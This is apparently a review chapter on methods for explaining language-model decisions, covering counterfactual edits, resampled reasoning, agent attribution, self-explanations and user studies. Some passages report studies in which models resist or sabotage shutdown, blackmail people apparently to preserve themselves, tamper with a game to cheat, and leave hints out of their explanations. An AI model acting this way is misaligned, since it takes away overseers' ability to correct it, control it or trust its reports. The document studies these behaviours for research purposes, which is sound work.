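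iFlip, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) introduced in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, adds a check. A language model writes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label isn't the chosen one, the edit goes back to the language model with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique. The loop stops at the first success, because further edits sometimes undid it.

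Researchers usually measure the validity of such edits by the label flip rate, the share of edited texts that get a different label from the original. For minimality, they turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the original's embedding and the edited text's. A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way. Wang and colleagues also measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable. These are their results with Llama 3.3 70B writing the edits:

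| Method | Film reviews: flipped | Film reviews: similarity | News topics: flipped | News topics: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4% | 0.868 | 41.6% | 0.707 |
| CGG | 88.7% | 0.869 | 52.6% | 0.694 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92.2% | 0.788 | 63.6% | 0.461 |
| iFlip with written critiques | 99.6% | 0.895 | 90.0% | 0.527 |

On film reviews, iFlip did best on both measures. On news topics, it flipped far more labels than the other methods, but its edits were much larger than those of FIZLE or CGG. An edit that rewrites half an article reveals little about which part mattered. The flip rate is also a lenient measure on news, because a change to any of the other three topics counts, even if it isn't the chosen one.

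Most of iFlip's advantage seems to come from checking and trying again. When a smaller model, OLMo2-7B, edited news articles, FIZLE flipped 30.8% of labels, repeated attempts without feedback flipped 74.2%, and attempts with written critiques flipped 73.5%. Three people rated edits to ten news articles and were more satisfied with iFlip's (5.13 out of 6) than with FIZLE's (2.93).

The classifiers in these tests always give the same input the same label, so checking each edit once is enough. With a language model that samples its answers, the loop would share CELL's weakness of judging each edit by a single reply. If the model gives the other answer 20% of the time regardless of the edit, five attempts will produce at least one false success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

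### Resampling the reasoning

When a model's reasoning is visible, an experimenter can test individual sentences in it. One older method is to stop the model after each sentence and have it answer immediately. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that this method underestimates the importance of early sentences. If a model decides to check its work but only does so ten sentences later, stopping it right after the decision will make the decision look unimportant.

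Their method lets the model finish. They keep the reasoning up to and including a sentence and have the model complete it 100 times. Then they remove that sentence and have the model continue from just before it, again 100 times. They ignore continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning, and compare the final answers:

importance = Σ p(answer without the sentence) × ln [p(answer without) / p(answer with)]

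A sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution of answers without the sentence and its distribution with it, which is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gets the right one 50% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. This measures the size of the effect, but not whether the sentence made the right answer more or less likely.

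Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-weight model wrote for hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier step had the most influence. The older method had ranked calculations as the most influential, probably because it didn't account for the plans that led to them. The new method takes a lot of computation, since the average solution had 144 sentences and generating 100 continuations from each means 14,400 continuations per solution.

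A model may also repeat an idea after an experimenter removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning before measuring the effect on the outcome. They used this method on a test in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Four open models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these sentences took about one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (an importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

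Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival sentences work more like rationalizations than causes. Their conclusion is convincing for the sentences themselves, but a motive could influence a model without being written down. Another of their experiments shows how this can happen. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked out reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the first part of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish. The more of it they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so the hint had biased many small steps rather than acting through a single sentence.

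Resampling also suggests that an idea may matter even if a handwritten edit expressing it has no effect. When the researchers inserted their own sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit.

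These methods only work on models that can be restarted in the middle of their reasoning, which rules out commercial models that hide their reasoning. An outsider can still resample an agent's whole actions. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (2026), Gerson and Aditya had agents play a form of noughts and crosses that they couldn't win fairly without giving up points for hints. Some agents cheated by tampering with the game. The researchers restarted four of o3's games before and after each action, 20 times each. Trying to read the opponent's source code made o3 more likely to cheat later, even though the attempt failed and gave it no information.

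With 20 runs on each side, a difference in rates has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the evidence from any one action is weak. But the same pattern appeared in all four games. GPT-5 did not show it.

### Finding what led an agent to act

An agent's context can include instructions, memories, search results and the output of tools, any of which may have prompted an action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, give the example of a customer who asks about a delayed parcel and receives a refund from a customer service agent. Nothing failed, so a search for errors would find nothing. They reveal the agent's history to the model one part at a time and measure how much each part raises the probability of the action:

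gain from part i = ln p(action | parts 1 to i) − ln p(action | parts 1 to i − 1)

In this case, the cause was a memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. If the memory had raised the probability of a refund from 0.02 to 0.40, its gain would be ln 20, about 3.0. The method then deletes sentences one at a time from the most influential parts to find which ones mattered. It needs token probabilities, and the researchers tested it on only eight cases that they had constructed. The gains also depend on the order of events. Even if a later document alone would have prompted the refund, the memory gets most of the credit because it came first.

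Deleting one part at a time has the opposite problem, because it can miss a cause that takes effect only when another is removed. In one task from the audit by Liao and colleagues, a traveller asks for two bags but has an old stored preference for four. The model, Qwen3-4B, correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the current request, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it went back to two. Deleting only the old preference from the full context would not have revealed its influence. This pattern of right, wrong and right again appeared in 2.4% of their comparisons. They had deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting information, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

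Different parts of an action can also have different causes. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's original request explains which booking number it used. A single ranking of influences would mix these causes together, so the method takes the question being asked as an input. It uses small open models to read the record and compare the action with an alternative that lacks the part in question, such as going ahead without a specific booking number. It then ranks the earlier steps by how much they influenced the choice between the two.

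A system built on three such models found the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model tested. It never has to run the agent, whereas deleting each part in turn took about 41 passes per action in the researchers' tests. At 93 runs per pass, a closed agent would need about 3,800 runs per action. The small models find the parts of the record that support the action, but the agent may not have relied on those parts, and Liu and colleagues make no claim about the agent's internal computation. The ranking is most useful for choosing which few parts to edit before rerunning the agent.

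### Why models resisted shutdown

The best-known use of edited instructions is an investigation of shutdown resistance. The research group Palisade reported that some models, partway through a set of mathematics problems, sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. One possible explanation was self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the instruction to finish the problems conflicted with the instruction to accept the shutdown. They describe their tests in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025).

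Gemini 2.5 Pro was run 1,000 times on each version of the task. A run counted as compliant only if the model's next action was the one that triggered the shutdown, so many of the failures were harmless, such as trying to save its answers.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and require the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also put the shutdown above everything else | 100% |
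| Same, but the shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks because a strong enough instruction can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause, as a critic argued in the comments on the post. The critic thought the models still reasoned that a shutdown would get in the way of their goal, but gave more weight to the explicit instruction. The edit also added an instruction for Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from this added instruction.

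The last row is better evidence because it removes the suspected cause without adding a stronger command. A model with a strong drive to survive should resist a shutdown after the task as well as during it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could still exist but argue that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

Clear instructions have not stopped every model from resisting shutdown. One of Palisade's prompts ended, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction", and *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that this reduced resistance without eliminating it. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not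 to. Placing the instruction in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules, made models less likely to obey it. Ambiguity is a good explanation of Gemini's behaviour in Google DeepMind's version of the test, but a less convincing one for a model that interferes 97% of the time after being explicitly told not to.

### What did the edit change?

An edit can change more than the experimenter intended, including whether the model treats the situation as a test. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply without a warning, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. A clearer instruction may have worked partly by answering that question.

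In *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), Aditya and Gerson ran into a similar difficulty when they studied Kimi K2.5, an open model. Kimi's task was to improve an email asking investors for money, but one of the company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Replacing the file with an ordinary legal review reduced that rate to zero. Removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35%, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single edit. Several edits together reduced it to about 3%.

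This suggests that ethics mattered most, but disclosure also depended on who would receive the email. Kimi disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. A model concerned only with ethics would presumably have told the regulator more often, so the recipient's financial stake seems to matter too. But a board differs from a regulator in other ways, such as already being inside the company, and we can't tell from this edit which difference mattered.

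Some of the effects were also small. With several other motives already removed, changing Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. By the formula above, reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 820 runs of each version.

Aditya and Gerson checked whether suspicion of being tested explained the results. Kimi's output mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and its behavior in those runs was almost the same as in the others. That is reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

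No one can look up the true reason for a model's action, so *Model Incrimination* (2026) relies on agreement between independent experiments. It recommends reading the model's reasoning for possible causes, then testing each one by editing the situation. Edits with different side effects are unlikely to mislead in the same way. For example, a task can be made to seem difficult by telling the model it is hard or by letting the model try and fail. In Gerson and Aditya's games, failing made models cheat more, but being told the task was hard did not always do so.

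### When an episode cannot run again

All these tests rerun the agent, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible after a real incident. An agent that sent an email at step 12 was responding to a mailbox that has since changed, and rerunning it could send another email. The investigator needs a saved copy of everything the agent could read or alter, and harmless stand-ins for its tools. *TRACER* (2026), a method for deciding how much of each tool's output an agent should keep, restarts an agent twice from the same saved copy, with and without one change. It uses the same random seeds for both runs, which cancels out much of the chance variation, so it needs only three pairs of runs for each comparison. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models that don't let them fix the seed.

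Without a snapshot, the investigator has to infer what the agent would have done from how similar agents behave. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) works through a case in which some agents prefer green rewards and others red, and only one of two doors is open. The reward an agent collects through one door is evidence of its type, and therefore of what it would have collected through the other. The inference depends on knowing what types of agent exist and how common they are. When a newly released model acts in an unfamiliar situation, the investigator may have no comparable agents to learn from.

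## Asking a model to explain itself

Someone who wants to know why a language model gave an answer can ask it. The model's own account of its reasons is called a self-explanation. Getting one takes one more message, whereas testing a single edit to a prompt can take nearly 200 runs. The user doesn't need access to the model's weights or token probabilities, or a prior guess about the cause. The user can also ask why-not and what-if questions in the same way, such as "Why didn't you recommend approval?" or "What would you have recommended if the applicant had a permanent job?"

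But the reply may be invented. A language model answers "why?" as it answers anything else, by producing text that is likely to come next. Its training text includes many reasons people have given for refusing loans, so it can write a plausible one whether or not that reason affected the refusal. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that MYCIN could print the rule it had just applied, whereas a language model's answer comes from a long nonlinear calculation.

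People invent reasons too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Language models can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with the user. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy among the sources of coherent but misleading explanations. A loan officer who asks "Was it the debt?" may get a yes only because the model tends to agree.

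### Testing an explanation by changing the input

An explanation usually implies how the model would respond to other inputs, and anyone who can rerun the model can check this. Suppose the lender's language model usually refuses the letter that mentions a divorce, and attributes the refusal to the applicant's irregular income. If that is right, describing a steady salary should raise the approval rate, and removing the divorce should make little difference. The lender makes each edit separately and compares the approval rates over many runs. If describing a steady salary raises approval from 30% to 32%, and removing the divorce raises it from 30% to 50%, the explanation is wrong about the cause.

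Some explanations, such as "I considered the application as a whole", are too vague to fail this test because they don't imply anything about the effect of a particular edit. An explanation can also pass without being faithful, as "The model approves homeowners" does in the credit example. Many published tests run each input only once, although *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that both answers and explanations can change from run to run.

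### Causes that explanations leave out

Another approach is to plant a cause of the model's answer and see whether it appears in the explanation. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt came first. The models followed the pattern, but it did not appear in their step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, used six types of hint to test newer models that reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the hint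 in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so 79.4% of the time when the hint came from "unauthorized access" to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer before.

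These figures do not show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The choice of judge also has a large effect. A second method, which began by searching for keywords, put the acknowledgement rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then presents the answer as the result of its own analysis, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

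Young also used keywords to compare the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that a user sees:

| Model | Hint mentioned in reasoning | Hint mentioned in final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

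Young suggests that the models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. That goes beyond the evidence, because the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to explain it, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But the gap is a problem for users of commercial models, who see at most a summary of the reasoning. Full reasoning may also be getting less useful, since OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor for problems.

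*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for evidence for option B, and that evidence might then determine the answer. The experiment by Macar and colleagues fits this view, because reasoning influenced by the hint swayed the model even without the hint. The explanation would then be incomplete rather than false, though this distinction won't help an auditor who is looking for the missing part.

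### Predicting the next answer

Planted hints reveal omissions, but they don't measure how much an explanation tells a reader about ordinary decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might first decide whether a described patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. The researchers then picked a real record that differed in one or two features, such as age. A second model predicted what the first would answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the first model answered, and the researchers checked both predictions. They calculated

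normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 possible points. Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

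Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. But a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations. The gain also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

The explanation led all five predictor models to the wrong answer in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model explaining itself. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Its stated principle does not explain why it chose the option that killed the men both times.

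A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it contains no inside knowledge. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
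| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, models' own explanations were more informative than an outside model's, which is good evidence that self-explanations contain some self-knowledge. But the difference is small, since the outside model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, even though it only had to suggest why someone might give that answer.

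### Twenty-eight people try it

The predictors in that experiment were language models, and people seem to benefit much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. In a second round, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634.

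| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Replaces a key term | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Reverses an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

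Each row covers 100 questions, so even the largest gain is only six more correct predictions. Across all rows, participants made 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Yet they became much more confident, though part of that rise may come from seeing the questions a second time.

Participants' written comments suggest that the explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed, participants had to guess. Persuasive details could also mislead them. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer about police officers.

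Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 0.15 and the weaker model's by about 0.31. The comparison with people is rough because these models could decline to predict, but on the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in such tests, and the gains reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* may not carry over to human readers.

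### Asking for the smallest change

A user can also ask a model for a counterfactual to its own decision. For example, a doctor might ask a model how a patient it rated high-risk would have to differ for it to predict low risk. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such answers are valid, meaning that the change does alter the prediction, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would.

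One study tested seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on three simple tasks about incomes, house prices and heart disease, each with two to four inputs. The researchers ran the models on every possible combination of inputs, up to 1,936 per task. This gave them each model's full decision boundary, and hence the smallest change that would alter its prediction in each case. Then they asked the models for counterfactuals and looked up what each model had predicted for the changed input.

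Most of the counterfactuals were valid but far too large. All of o3's were valid, but on house prices they overshot the smallest change that would have worked by an average of 42% of the distance across the dataset. When asked what would make it price a house above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. That answer is true but not very helpful, because it doesn't show how small a change would be enough.

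The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work, and the models mostly made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change only 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since the reasoning models picked the closest of four options at least 98% of the time. Randomness doesn't explain it either. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. A better clue is that, in 30 samples of its reasoning, a DeepSeek-R1 model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training doesn't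 reward a model for predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A counterfactual that changes the input more than necessary can still be a good starting point for finding the smallest change that works. Suppose a model rejects an applicant with an income of 40 and gives 100 as an income that would be enough. The user can run the model at 100 to check, then repeatedly test the midpoint between the highest rejected income and the lowest approved one. If the model approves 70 and 55, rejects 47.5 and approves 51.25, the boundary is between 47.5 and 51.25. With a language model, each step may need several runs.

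### Evidence of self-knowledge

Models can accurately report some things about themselves that an observer would struggle to work out. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour. Without such training, most models predicted themselves no better than they predicted other models. A model could also succeed by working out its answer and reporting a feature of it, which would not explain why it gave that answer.

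Models can also describe tendencies they learned from examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code. The model could then state, "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe itself.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models' reports about themselves can include quantities. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as a Macbeth who was buying a flat. Each person had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices, to estimate the weights the models actually used. They asked the models to report those weights in separate conversations, so the models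 couldn't infer them by rereading their choices.

The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was close to zero for the original models, which had not learned these preferences, so common sense alone can't explain the correlations. Training on correct reports for half of the imaginary people raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For GPT-4o, the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights before this training and about 55% after it.

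Training can also teach a model to describe its internal activity. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what kinds of input, such as the names of cities, activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale of 0 to 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74.1 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 on the same features, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than being the same model. In another task, closer to a what-if query, the models learned to predict whether deleting part of a prompt would change the answer, and Li and colleagues report a self-knowledge advantage there too.

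The most direct experiments change a model's internal state and test whether it can detect the change. Lindsey (2026) describes one, first reported by Anthropic in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the internal activity that a word such as "dust" produces and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and identified the concept before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text.

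Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and location, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Most other models did worse. Success depended on the layer of the network and the kind of word, and abstract nouns such as "justice" worked best. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. He warns that the vivid details in many replies may be invented, even when the model has identified the concept correctly.

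A model may be able to notice that something is odd without monitoring its internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The researchers could not test Claude Opus 4.1 this way because only Anthropic can alter its internal activity. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels based on their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well.

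### When to believe a self-explanation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that models can have special access to their own workings on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably. That is a fair reading of the experiments, and even the successes give limited reason to trust the explanations models give in everyday use. The preferences in Plunkett's experiment applied to many choices, whereas a user usually wants to know what caused one answer. Detecting an injected word a fifth of the time also does not show that a model can trace why it recommended surgery.

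The hint studies and the prediction studies seem to disagree because they measure different things. An explanation can correctly name age and blood pressure as the factors behind most of a model's medical predictions, yet omit a professor's opinion that changed one of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from settings where models have no clear incentive to misreport. Self-explanations are therefore more useful for suggesting possible causes than for ruling them out.

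Suppose the loan officer thinks there is a 30% chance that the divorce influenced the refusal, and the model's explanation doesn't mention it. If models acknowledge such influences 70% of the time and never claim one that wasn't there, the chance falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.70), or about 11%. If they acknowledge them 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, it falls only to about 24%. In that case, the officer would have learned very little about the divorce by asking, and would still need to edit the letter and run the model again.

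## How people use why-not and counterfactual answers

A true answer can still fail to help the person who asked. An applicant may misunderstand it, and a loan officer may accept it without checking. Researchers study how often this happens by showing people explanations and then measuring what they know, decide or prefer, but these three measures often give conflicting results.

### "Why" compared with "why not"

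In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared answers to why, why not, how to and what if questions. More than 200 people studied examples of a decision tree's decisions, with explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. The main result, as Xuan, Small and colleagues summarize it in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, was that why explanations gave the best understanding. Why explanations also made people trust the system more. People who saw why-not explanations understood the system less well but still did adequately on the test.

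This may be weaker evidence than it seems against Miller's view that people who ask why usually want a contrast. The test covered the system as a whole, and a contrastive answer leaves out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. For example, someone who knows only that the animal classifier answered zebra rather than tiger because of the hooves can't tell when it would answer horse. The participants also had no stake in the decisions they saw, so many may not have had a foil in mind.

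People can also learn by running what-if queries themselves. Cheng and colleagues (2019) built an interface to a university admissions model that let people change an applicant's details and see how the prediction changed. Maruf and colleagues report that people who used it scored higher on a test of how well they understood the model than people who saw a static display, and also rated their own understanding higher.

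Maruf and colleagues' own two studies measured people's opinions of explanations, not their understanding. In the first, the basic explanation listed the tests that led a decision tree to its prediction. The contrastive version also addressed the outcome someone might have expected from the data, as in the childcare example. People generally rated the contrastive version at least as highly as the basic one for completeness, helping them understand the system's reasoning and persuading them to act on the prediction. They valued it most when the tree's prediction differed from what they had expected, which fits Miller's account that surprise creates the foil.

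The second study used predictions of heart disease risk. Participants aimed to understand the prediction, change it or keep it the same. After reading a basic explanation, they chose from six follow-up questions. Whatever their goal, they most often asked which changes would lead to a specific different prediction. They rated the answers highly for changing the prediction and also found them useful for the other two goals.

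The designers Liao and colleagues interviewed at IBM had ranked such questions low when answering for their users. Maruf's result suggests that the designers underestimated the demand. But the result may overestimate demand, because people who pick a question from a list might never have thought to ask it.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

People may like an explanation, and even learn from it, without making better decisions. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues ran experiments on three sets of questions with an AI system that was about as accurate as the participants. People who received the system's advice did better than people or the system alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

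Bansal and colleagues also observed that earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the AI system was more accurate on its own than its users. The arithmetic for warnings applies here in reverse. If an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises by 8 points when the system is right 90% of the time and doesn't change when it is right half the time.

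Such an explanation doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A sign reading "Trust the computer" would work as well if it raised acceptance by the same amount. An experiment with a very accurate system can therefore show that an explanation helped people judge the advice only if it reports results for right and wrong advice separately.

Buçinca and colleagues (2025) had more success with explanations built around a person's likely mistake. They argue that an ordinary explanation justifies the system's choice without addressing what the person was thinking. Their method predicts a person's likely choice and uses it as the foil.

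Suppose a loan officer tends to approve anyone with a high income, and the credit model refuses an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 30 (in thousands). The log-odds of repayment are 5 − 6 − 1 = −2, where 5 comes from income, −6 from debt and −1 is a constant. An ordinary explanation would list those three numbers, but one aimed at the officer's likely mistake would show that an income of 50 is enough only for a debt of up to 20.

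In an experiment with 628 people, these contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions on their own, compared with ordinary explanations, without reducing the accuracy of decisions they made with the system's help. This is some of the best evidence that contrastive answers can do more than please people, because it measures a skill people keep after the advice is gone. The method doesn't require people to state their foil, but it needs a good prediction of what they would choose. For example, an officer who had already noticed the debt would learn little from the explanation above.

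### Counterfactuals and house prices

A typical counterfactual gives a single value for each input that changes. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do better with a range. For example, a point counterfactual might be that the predicted price of a house would have been €50,000 lower if its living area had been 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual might give a range of 90 to 100 square metres.

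They recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and assigned each at random to one of four groups. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or scores for the importance of each feature. The model predicted the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, and accounted for 77% of the variation in prices on new houses. Everyone completed three blocks of tasks:

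| Task | Houses | Interval counterfactuals compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the price after seeing the model's prediction and any explanation | 20 | Smaller errors |
| Estimate both the price and the model's prediction, without seeing the prediction first | 20 | No significant difference |
| Choose whether to use the model's estimate or one's own, with all ten features visible | 15 | Chose the model more often |
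| Make the same choice with three features hidden | 15 | No significant difference |

Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their data don't support their conclusion that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior to the others. In the first block, interval counterfactuals reduced errors by 0.164 standard deviations compared with no explanation, and point counterfactuals reduced them by 0.123. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.079). That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the 0.04 difference between the two kinds of counterfactual.

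The first block also doesn't show that people understood the model, although the researchers treat it as a measure of understanding. Participants could see the model's prediction, so they could reduce their errors just by staying closer to it. The second block is a better test because people had to work out the model's prediction themselves, and none of the explanations helped them do that.

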